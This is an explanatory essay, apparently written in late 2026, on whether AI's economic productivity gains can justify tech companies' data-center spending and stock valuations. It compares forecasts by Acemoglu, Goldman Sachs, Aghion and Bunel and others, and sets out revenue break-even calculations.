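# Do AI's productivity gains justify its market valuations and investment?

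## The dispute and the quantities it compares

Economists and investors have argued since 2023 about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic output, and whether that can justify the money invested in it. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined total of more than $700 billion in 2026, largely on data centers and their chips. Companies connected with AI have gained trillions of dollars in market value since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The best-known forecasts of how much AI will add to the economy differ by a factor of about ten.

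The question has no single answer, because a technology can enrich an economy while the people who funded it lose money. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center that saves its customers $20 billion worth of work over its lifetime. Ignoring running costs, the economy is $10 billion better off. But if competition from other data centers pushes prices down until customers pay only $8 billion in total, the customers gain $12 billion and the builder loses $2 billion.

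### How the dispute arose

In March 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, forecast that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and computer code) could raise the world's gross domestic product (GDP) by 7% over about ten years. A year later Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise total factor productivity, a narrower measure than GDP, by about 0.7% in the United States over ten years. Both estimates start from individual work tasks, but they differ in how many of those tasks they assume AI will take on and how much it will save on each.

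The argument turned to money in June 2024, when Goldman Sachs published a report titled "Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?" According to the bank's later summary of the report, technology firms, other corporations and utilities were set to spend around $1 trillion on AI in the coming years. The bank interviewed two sceptics for the report: Acemoglu and its own head of global equity research, Jim Covello, who doubted that AI would solve problems valuable enough to justify the cost. The report also included the views of Goldman's optimists, among them Briggs. Acemoglu and Covello both appeared on the bank's podcast on July 16, 2024, according to *Goldman Sachs Exchanges* (2024), a notice from MIT Shaping the Future of Work, the research center where Acemoglu is a faculty director.

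Acemoglu and Covello were sceptical about different things. Acemoglu's estimate concerns the output of a whole economy, whereas Covello asked whether the buyers of the chips would get their money back. Someone could accept the 7% and still agree with Covello, or accept the 0.7% and expect a few companies to do very well out of AI.

Two fund managers at Goldman's asset management arm, Sung Cho and Brook Dane, were more hopeful after meeting executives from 20 technology companies that year. The finance chief of a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and computing companies, which build most of the data centers) had told Dane that the company was earning a good return on its AI chips because better recommendations kept people on its platforms for longer, which made room for more advertising. It is less clear how much this adds to national output, since some of the same attention and advertising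 would otherwise have gone to other companies. Dane also acknowledged that if AI ended up doing only coding and customer service, the industry was overspending massively.

### Measures of output

Labor productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined, so that growth from simply adding machines does not count. Take a bakery where ten bakers make 200 loaves an hour. If the owner buys more ovens and the same bakers then make 220, labor productivity has risen by 10%, from 20 loaves per baker to 22. TFP may not have moved at all, because more capital went in to get the extra bread out. If the bakers reach 220 by reorganizing the shift, with the ovens they already had, labor productivity and TFP both rise by 10%. Economists tie the two measures together with an approximate formula:

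growth in labor productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked)

If the capital share is 40% and capital per hour grows by 5% a year, labor productivity grows by 2% a year even without TFP growth. Data centers are capital, so a large enough building boom can raise output per worker without raising TFP. The tenfold gap between the two forecasts partly reflects different measures, because Acemoglu forecasts US TFP and Goldman forecasts world GDP. Using the same measure for both narrows the gap somewhat, but most of it remains.

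Both forecasts describe a one-time rise in the level of output or productivity, spread over ten years, which readers easily mistake for a change in the yearly growth rate. A rise of 0.7% over ten years adds about 0.07% a year, and a rise of 7% adds about 0.68%. An economy with an output of 100 that would otherwise grow by 2% a year reaches 121.9 after ten years. An extra 0.7% brings it to 122.8, and an extra 7% to 130.4. If the gain is a one-time rise, growth then returns to 2% and the economy stays 0.7% or 7% larger than it would have been. If the faster growth continued for fifty years, the economy would end up 3.5% larger in the low case and 40% larger in the high one. Whether AI permanently changes the growth rate matters greatly to shareholders because they are paying for profits decades away.

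It is too early to check either forecast against the national accounts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and they attribute the recent pickup in U.S. productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They still think the effects will likely become large and lasting.

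### Spending, profit and price

Capital income is the part of output that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. If AI raises a firm's yearly output from $100 million to $107 million, and owners receive 40% of output, capital income rises by $2.8 million. Most of that belongs to the owners of the firm that uses the AI. The AI supplier receives only what the firm agrees to pay for it.

Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centers and chips. Accountants spread the cost over the life of the asset. Alphabet, for example, generally assumes that its servers have a useful life of six years. On that assumption, a company that buys $6 billion of servers pays the full amount at once but subtracts only $1 billion a year from its profits. The seller books the whole $6 billion as revenue immediately. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, points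 out in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026) that this is why the building boom has raised the total earnings of American companies over the past year while reducing the builders' cash. He thinks those earnings have also held up share prices while interest rates have risen sharply.

Market value is a company's share price times its number of shares, so a company with 10 billion shares at $200 each has a market value of $2 trillion. Present value is what a stream of future income is worth today, with later income discounted more heavily. The discount rate is the yearly rate of that reduction. At a discount rate of 5%, a profit of $100 that arrives in ten years is worth $100 / 1.05¹⁰, or about $61, today. At 8% it is worth about $46. Discount rates tend to move with the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation), and when they rise, companies whose profits are furthest in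 the future lose the most value.

Cho's case for the spending in 2024 was in effect an argument about present value. He said the return might not look great over one or two years, but a stream of returns lasting 20 years could justify the outlay. The argument depends heavily on that duration. At a discount rate of 8%, a $10 billion investment breaks even on about $1 billion a year if the income lasts 20 years, but needs about $2.2 billion a year if it lasts six years, the life of a server.

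### The size of the investment in late 2026

The trillion dollars that looked so large in 2024 has turned out to be a low figure. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the fund company, has hyperscalers spending $97 billion in 2020, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. For 2026 the four biggest spenders raised their plans as the year went on. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the figures from their reports to investors:

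| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | about $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter alone, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, Associated Press).

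The companies plan to increase spending again in 2027, though they have given few figures so far. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Microsoft told analysts on October 28 that its spending should accelerate in the first half of the year. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely for 2027, and the forecasts in Vanguard's chart, which predate the third-quarter reports, total about $1.1 trillion.

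Spending on this scale has begun to exceed the cash that some of the companies generate from their operations. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital expenditure of $51.4 billion in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow. Alphabet has sold both stock and debt, and has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion for the quarter, and the company expects it to stay positive through its financial year, which ends in June 2027. The four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

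US technology investment as a share of GDP has risen above its late-1990s peak, and more steeply than it rose then, according to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (July 2026). The bank's analysts add that the present boom is narrower than the one in the 1990s and has not yet lasted as long.

Shareholders reacted badly to the third-quarter reports. Alphabet's stock fell sharply on October 29, the day after its results, and Amazon's lost 7% in after-hours trading that evening. The wider market fell a week later. On Thursday, November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index dropped by close to 6% and the broader S&P 500 by 4%. Damodaran had expected turbulence, but not so soon or so strong. That day's loss was still small compared with the roughly $27 trillion in market value that AI-related companies had added between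 November 2022 and July 2026, by Goldman's count. A fall in prices also doesn't show whether they had been too high, because shares can lose value either when investors expect smaller profits or when the discount rate rises and expected profits stay the same.

### Three questions and the chain between them

Damodaran suggests that investors may be starting to distinguish between companies they used to buy and sell as a group. Suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia make money when someone builds a data center, even if it never fills up. The builders, mostly hyperscalers, need tenants to rent the capacity. Some tenants, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell AI products and need customers of their own. The money to recover a data center's cost must ultimately come from those customers, who will keep paying only while the work they get done is worth more to them than the bill.

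The chain therefore starts with an exposed task, meaning a work task that AI could do or speed up, whether or not using it would save money. If firms save money by using AI on enough of these tasks, and enough firms do so, productivity rises across the economy. Some of the saving goes to AI companies as revenue, and the rest goes to the firms that use AI, their workers and their customers. The AI companies and the builders have to use that revenue to cover running costs and then recover their capital expenditure before the equipment wears out or goes out of date. Any remaining profit belongs to shareholders, who have already paid for it in the price of their shares.

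Three separate questions sit along this chain:

1. **Does AI benefit the economy?** The comparison is between output with AI and output without it, in TFP or GDP, and it makes no difference who receives the gain.
2. **Does the investment pay back?** Here the present value of AI revenue, after running costs, has to exceed the capital expenditure. Savings that customers keep for themselves do not count.
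3. **Are the share prices right?** This sets market value against the present value of the profits that shareholders can reasonably expect. A company whose data centers earn 12% a year may have invested well, and its shares can still disappoint anyone who bought them at a price that assumed 20%.

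## From tasks to productivity: why estimates differ tenfold

Most of the tenfold gap comes from the numbers that economists put into one short formula. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, takes it from Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 about how savings on single activities add up across an economy. If a task accounts for 1% of the cost of everything the economy produces, and that task becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.1% fewer resources. Summing over every task that AI affects gives the gain in total factor productivity:

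TFP gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The formula is an approximation, and it works best when the savings are small.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Take $100 of US output. Exposed tasks account for about $20 of it. Acemoglu expects that within ten years firms will find AI worth its cost on 23% of those tasks, which leaves $4.60. AI saves 27% of the labor cost there, but labor makes up only 53.5% of the total cost of such tasks, so the total cost falls by 27% × 53.5%, or 14.4%. A 14.4% saving on $4.60 is 66 cents:

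0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes an earlier version of the estimate, 0.71%. The same multiplication gives this figure when labor's share is 57%.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, trace the sources of the other inputs. The 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 rated which work tasks a language model could speed up significantly. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision (software that interprets images) and estimated that, at the costs of the time, US firms would save money by using it on 23% of the tasks it could do. The 27% is the average productivity gain from two experiments. Customer service workers gained 14% in their first month with an AI assistant, and professionals using ChatGPT gained 40%.

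Higher productivity also makes new equipment more worthwhile, so firms add capital and GDP rises by more than TFP. Acemoglu puts the GDP gain at 1% to 1.5% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, interview in *Fortune*).

He suspects that even 0.66% is too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Many future tasks depend heavily on context and are harder to learn. Accounting for these harder tasks lowers his estimate to 0.53%.

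### Larger inputs in the same formula

Aghion and Bunel, two French economists, keep Acemoglu's formula and change what goes into it:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068, or 6.8%

Their 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities a job requires. Studies that rate tasks one by one find only 18.5% to 20%. For the profitable share, they start from the same 23% as Acemoglu but object that this figure assumes the cost of AI stays constant for a decade. Svanberg and colleagues themselves project that about half of the tasks will become worth automating within ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if they fall by 50% a year. The 40% saving includes a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu had left it out because its task was too narrowly defined.

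The higher exposure figure alone raises the gain from 0.66% to 2.0%, the higher profitable share alone raises it to 1.4%, and the larger saving alone raises it to 1.0%. Changing labor's share has little effect. No single change comes close to a factor of ten, but the inputs multiply, so an economist who is somewhat more optimistic about each of them gets a much larger total. Aghion and Bunel combine the lowest and highest values they found in the literature and get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

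*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest set of inputs. It presents three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme, and assigns them no probabilities. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September, though the views are the authors' own. The table compares the paper's inputs with the earlier ones and follows *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a comparison from the MIT Stone Center, Acemoglu's own research center.

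| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving on each | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labor's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
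| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms. Their 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 correspond to cost cuts of about 26%, 36% and 55%.

In these scenarios, GDP rises much more than TFP, and by 2030 it is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI. The difference comes from investment in capital. When AI takes over a task completely, the money that paid wages for it goes to the owners of machines instead, even if the cost saving is small. The higher return leads owners to build more machines, which raises output further. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

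Growth in the three scenarios reaches 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. For comparison, the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s, according to the economist Diane Coyle in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026).

### Goldman's forecast and its timing

According to Cunningham's summary, Briggs and Kodnani's 2023 report used O*NET, a US database that describes the work done in more than 900 occupations. They judged that AI could do 13 of its 39 types of work activity, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale, and excluded outdoor and physical jobs. Where AI could do at least half of a job's tasks, they assumed it would probably replace the worker. Where it could do 10% to 49%, they assumed the worker would stay and use it. These assumptions put 7% of US employment in the group AI would replace and 63% in the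 group it would assist.

The economic gain comes from lower labor costs and from the other work people do with the time they save. Briggs and Kodnani estimate that this gain would raise annual US labor productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI.

The gap between the two forecasts is narrower when measured in GDP. Acemoglu's 1% to 1.5% is roughly a seventh to a fifth of Goldman's 7% for the world. The gap is wider for the United States alone, where Goldman's forecast of just under 1.5 points a year for ten years comes to about 15%, at least ten times Acemoglu's GDP figure.

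The dates matter even more. Acemoglu's ten-year period began in 2024, while Goldman's begins only once AI is widely adopted. In a later forecast, Goldman Sachs expected AI to start having a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034. If that boost rises in a straight line from zero in 2026, it makes the US economy about 1.8% larger by 2034, not far above Acemoglu's 1% to 1.5%. The true gap is slightly larger, because Goldman's economists try to exclude technological progress that was already in their growth forecasts. Still, Goldman and Acemoglu are fairly close for the years up to 2034, and disagree mainly about how large the gains eventually become.

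Goldman's later forecast kept the 1.5 points a year as its baseline for the decade of wide adoption. Taken at face value, gains of that size could raise world GDP by as much as 15% in the long run. Briggs and Kodnani forecast a smaller rise, partly to avoid the double counting and partly because productivity growth tends to slow as countries develop. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs has since updated his estimate of the effect on jobs and expects many of the layoffs not to happen until a recession.

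Most other forecasts fall between Acemoglu's and Goldman's. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2023 that AI would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a paper from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth in highly exposed economies such as the United States and Britain, and up to 50% less in several others.

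Many of these forecasts share inputs, so counting how many agree would be misleading. According to Cunningham's summaries, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used Acemoglu's exposure, adoption and savings figures for Europe, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, used the same 23%. Among the optimistic forecasts, the Bank for International Settlements assumed 1.5 points a year, based partly on Goldman's estimate.

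### How well the low estimate has held up

Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2023, and some are now more outdated than others. His estimate of a 27% cost saving per task has held up. Korinek and colleagues reviewed more recent field trials and studies of leading firms and chose starting values equivalent to cost cuts of 26% to 36%.

The 20% exposure figure looks too low as a ceiling for 2034, because actual use may already be close to it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people already do 14% of US work with significant help from AI. They call this estimate conservative. It relies on late-2025 usage data from a single assistant, Anthropic's Claude, and gives only half weight to tasks where the AI assists a person.

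However, Korinek and colleagues assume that people use AI only about one in ten times they perform such a task, so it touches roughly 1.4% of all work. With a saving of 0.30 and a labor share of 60%, that implies a TFP gain of about 0.25% by mid-2026. This is a rough calculation from assumed inputs, but the gain would be more than a third of Acemoglu's ten-year total after two and a half years. It would also be small enough to fit Carollo and colleagues' finding that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far.

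Acemoglu had not raised his estimate by June 2026. He told *Fortune* that he expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks. He accepts that the technology is impressive, and said so again in October in a debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), but he doubts how much it will save. Automation raises productivity a lot only when machines do a task much more cheaply or much better than people, and the cost of fitting AI into a business can cancel out a small advantage. He also argued in a 2024 article that most effects within a decade must come from existing technologies and improvements to them.

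That argument was stronger in 2024, when he could treat the coming improvements as modest. It still has some force because firms reorganize slowly. Aghion and Bunel describe how early factories ran all their machines from one central shaft. Electric power did little for productivity until the 1910s, about thirty years after its invention, when factories gave each machine its own small motor and could rearrange the floor into an assembly line.

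The estimate also leaves out the possible benefits of new kinds of work, because it counts only savings on tasks that people already do. Acemoglu agrees that new kinds of work could change the result, and would like to see AI that lets workers offer services they could not offer before. His example of such an expansion in services is podcasts, which greatly increased the demand for news.

The other is faster science, which could in principle matter more than everything else because better research can raise growth year after year. Korinek and colleagues find little of this effect before 2030. In their model, an economy that is 5% larger can spend 5% more on research, which raises TFP growth only from 1.00% to 1.05% a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is just 0.6% higher by 2030, because much research still depends on physical work and the benefits build up over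 decades. They say this is probably a lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. Acemoglu's omission of science therefore has a limited effect on his ten-year estimate, unless that feedback turns out to be strong.

### Why capable AI may not bring explosive growth

The 6.8% estimate also has weak points. The study behind the 60% measured the share of tasks exposed to AI, and Aghion and Bunel had to assume that those tasks made up a similar share of GDP. They support their estimate by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during Europe's electricity boom in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during America's digital boom around 2000. Those figures are for labor productivity, which includes the effect of added capital, so they make a TFP gain of 0.68 points a year look plausible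 but don't confirm it. After each boom ended, productivity growth was also slower than it had been before the boom began.

Some forecasts are far higher than 6.8%. Epoch AI, a research group, built a model in which the economy may grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. Ege Erdil, one of the model's developers, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, although the model can produce that result.

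The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They grant that a textbook growth model can easily produce it. For it to happen in practice, though, five things must all go right:

- Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy.
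- People have to keep spending heavily on the things it produces.
- Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to make it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
- AI has to automate research so well that technology itself advances explosively.

The condition about spending is the least obvious. Suppose AI did half of all work for free, and the people who used to do it moved to the other half. With twice as many workers, that half could produce about twice as much. If the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, total output would double but grow no further. Doubling over 15 years is growth of 4.7% a year. Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. He cites a paper by Charles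 Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which they limit the gain in output to 4% by 2040. Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, which is another reason not to read the extreme one as a forecast.

Coyle's objection is about demand. She writes that almost all economic studies of AI examine how much more people could produce, and few examine what they would want the extra output for.

Moll and Imas consider growth of 4% to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. After ten years at that rate, the economy would be 21% to 34% larger than if it had grown 2% a year, a bigger gain than Goldman's 15%.

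Moll has also bet on his view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. Moll and a partner win unless US GDP per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three opponents, including the philosopher William MacAskill. If the losers forfeit their stakes, those odds are fair when the chance of such a year is 20%. Taking Moll's side therefore makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance is below 20%, even if they don't think such growth is "extremely unlikely".

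## Whether AI revenue can repay the investment

Covello objected to the spending mainly because of its cost, in an interview in *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), the Goldman Sachs report that shifted the debate to financial returns. He estimated that data centers, power supply and applications would cost over $1 trillion and asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. Earlier technologies, he said, had been cheaper from the start than what they replaced. Amazon, for example, could undercut Barnes & Noble because it had no bookshops to run. He argued that AI replaced low-wage work with very expensive machines, so it could repay its cost only by doing complex and valuable work.

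He didn't think AI could do that kind of work. He said that even basic summaries often came out illegible, and that when Goldman used AI to update the historical data in its company models, the job went faster but cost six times as much.

He also did not expect costs to fall far enough. Computer chips kept getting cheaper because rivals forced Intel to cut its prices, but Nvidia had no serious competitor in AI chips. He pointed to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Over twenty years, the price of its machines had risen from tens of millions of dollars to, in some cases, hundreds of millions. Kash Rangan, who covers software companies for Goldman, responded in the same report with the example of a Sun Microsystems server that cost $64,000 in 1997. Within three years, standard chips and open-source software could do the same job for a fiftieth of the price.

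### How the argument has held up

In 2024 Covello ranked AI below the internet, mobile phones and laptops. By August 2026 he thought it could be one of the most transformative technologies of our lifetime, according to Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the AI Investment Landscape* (2026).

He was also wrong about the cost of a given capability. In November 2022, a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens to use (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). By October 2024, the price was 7 cents, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Prices for the best models have also fallen, even as the models improved. *Moat or Mirage*, from the investment firm Research Affiliates, adds that open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves, limit what the leading labs can charge.

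Total spending rose even though prices fell. If the price of a task falls by 90% and customers buy twenty times as many, they spend twice as much. Suppliers' costs rose too. In the spring of 2026, Bank of America found AI costs rising at four of the big technology companies, according to Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026).

Cheaper AI helps customers but can hurt the owners of existing hardware. A data center built in 2025 has to compete in 2028 with newer machines that do the same work for less. Dubach argues in *AI Capex Arms Race* that falling prices may stimulate demand but also shorten the time in which expensive equipment can earn an adequate return. The companies that paid for the buildings and chips now bear more of the risk, whereas Covello had feared that AI would stay too expensive for its users.

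Rangan's argument has weakened too. He trusted this boom more than the one in the 1990s because established companies with plenty of capital were leading it, and they could raise more very cheaply. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet is on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026, for the first time. The companies therefore rely increasingly on leases, joint ventures and private lenders.

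Covello has become more doubtful about returns. In June 2026 he said that the industry had moved further from making money over the previous two years (Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a podcast transcript). In August he said that chip makers were the only companies in the chain making money from AI, which he considers unsustainable because their customers eventually have to make money too.

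He misjudged the timing when he guessed in 2024 that investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade within 12 to 18 months if no important uses appeared. But he warned that bubbles can take a long time to burst, and advised investors to keep their shares in chip makers, utilities and hyperscalers, in that order of preference. Chip makers have since done better than the wider stock market.

### Whether customers gain enough to pay

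Covello now tells investors to ask whether the end user makes or saves money. Consumers have adopted AI very quickly, but most of them use free versions, according to Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026). Much of the revenue therefore has to come from businesses.

Some of the best evidence on businesses comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that quality held up, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much useful software, because developers with a target to meet can split their work into smaller changes.

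Other research finds that much of the productivity gain does not reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Even a 30% gain could pay for a lot of AI. If a programmer who costs $150,000 a year finishes 30% more work, the extra work is worth up to $45,000, far more than a $200-a-month subscription. But it is worth that much only if somebody wants the additional software, and the download figures give some reason to doubt that.

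Outside programming, the evidence is thinner. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and the share was flat. But a company can benefit from AI without earning more. Covello argued in 2024 that companies using AI shouldn't be expected to gain higher valuations, because if one company can cut its costs with a robot, so can its competitors, and then none of them can keep the saving as profit. The same competition may even help companies that sell AI, because a business whose rivals all use AI can't easily stop buying it.

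Companies that use AI can look for cheaper suppliers. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) points out that companies have started to cut back on AI spending, and that large ones such as AT&T are moving more of their work to open-source models. AT&T may get as much out of AI as before while the leading labs receive less money from it.

### Gains that may arrive too late

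The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a major new technology leads firms to invest heavily in things that official statistics mostly miss, such as new procedures and training. In their account, this is why national productivity can at first show as little effect as the Federal Reserve staff paper found.

If a firm that produces 100 units a year moves 5% of its staff to redesigning how it works, and output falls to 95, measured productivity drops by 5%, although the staff are building something of lasting value. If the redesign later raises output to 110, measured productivity jumps, and the statistics overstate the improvement because they never counted the redesign as an investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such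 investments for computer hardware and software would make US total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017.

If the theory is right, firms that reorganized early should pull ahead of similar firms that waited, and more companies should report higher profits as they finish reorganizing. If early adopters stopped spending on reorganization and still had no lead a few years later, that would be strong evidence against the theory. McKinsey's figure has stayed flat at 37%, which is weak evidence against it, though a few years is not long by the standards of earlier technologies.

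Investors could lose money even if Brynjolfsson is right, because AI could take longer to pay off than the chips in today's data centers will last. Electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80% (Bernstein and Cummings, *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, 2026). Eric Sheridan, an optimist in Goldman's 2024 report, recalled that the first wave of web investment began in the mid-1990s and earned a positive return on capital only in the late 2000s or early 2010s.

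### Bernstein and Cummings's calculation

Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, estimate that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it. They calculate that over the next six years the companies need revenue with a present value of $2.4 trillion to break even, or $3.8 trillion to match the return on their existing businesses.

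The six companies would need $520 billion to $850 billion in revenue in the next year alone. Bernstein and Cummings put this at roughly three to four and a half times this year's AI revenue, which implies that the companies now earn about $170 billion to $190 billion a year from AI.

Revenue has to cover electricity, staff and taxes before it repays any investment, so the amount needed depends heavily on those costs. To recover $1.2 trillion in equal yearly amounts over six years, at a discount rate of 9%, the companies need a total of $1.6 trillion after costs. If running costs and taxes take a third of revenue, the companies need $2.4 trillion in sales, the same as Bernstein and Cummings's break-even figure. If running costs and taxes take half, they need $3.2 trillion.

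It is also hard to say which revenue comes from AI. Bernstein and Cummings try to count only the AI business but acknowledge that the line between it and the hyperscalers' other businesses is unclear. Extra advertising revenue from better recommendations is a return on the chips even if a company never labels it as AI revenue. AI may also protect sales that a company would otherwise have lost, for example if people moved their searches from Google to a rival's chatbot, but those sales don't show up as growth. A calculation that leaves out these benefits makes the investment look worse than it is.

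The six companies also plan to keep building. Bernstein and Cummings estimate that they will spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which would require $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion of revenue over ten years. The low end of that range is roughly the companies' total revenue for the past ten years.

Their October follow-up compares this with independent estimates. Most of these show the industry needing $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030, which is five to six times its current AI revenue on the broadest assumptions. That implies current revenue of $400 billion to $600 billion, more than twice the figure implied by the September article. Some of the difference may come from counting more companies, and some probably comes from how AI revenue is defined.

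Whether customers could pay so much depends partly on the dispute over productivity. AI suppliers can earn more than the economy gains. When a firm replaces $100 of labor with $70 of AI, the supplier earns $70 and the firm saves $30. But the firm won't pay more than $100 for the AI. Under Acemoglu's assumptions, wages for all the tasks where AI is worth using total about 2.5% of output, or roughly $0.9 trillion a year in a US economy of $35 trillion, and perhaps $3 trillion worldwide if the same share applied. Suppliers would have to collect most of that money to meet the 2030 target, which would leave customers little reason to switch. These figures leave out advertising and consumer subscriptions, but if Acemoglu is right, much of the planned investment is unlikely to pay back.

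The target looks much more reachable on the assumptions of Goldman's Briggs. In the 2024 report, he expected AI to eventually automate 25% of all work tasks. With labor receiving 62% of output, the wages for those tasks would exceed $5 trillion a year in the United States alone. He also estimated that AI would add 6.1% to US GDP by 2034. That is well above the 1.8% implied by Goldman's published growth forecast, because it adds back the investment that AI diverts from other technologies and accounts for the slower growth he would expect without AI. By this measure, his estimate is far above Acemoglu's even for 2034.

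In September 2026, Goldman's analysts also found that the hyperscalers' AI revenue was below break-even, though they were more confident of an eventual return (Peck, 2026, *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*). The bank's economists defend the spending partly with an estimate of the present value of AI's gains. Peck points out that Bernstein and Cummings assume no significant rise in the cost of capital, although interest rates are rising. Higher rates would raise the revenue target further. Cummings expects AI to produce trillions of dollars in profits eventually, but not soon enough to justify these investments.

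### Chip life and circular financing

Technology companies generally expect an AI chip to earn revenue for five or six years. At a discount rate of 8%, $10 billion of chips must bring in $2.2 billion a year to break even over six years, or $3.9 billion a year if newer chips make them worthless after three.

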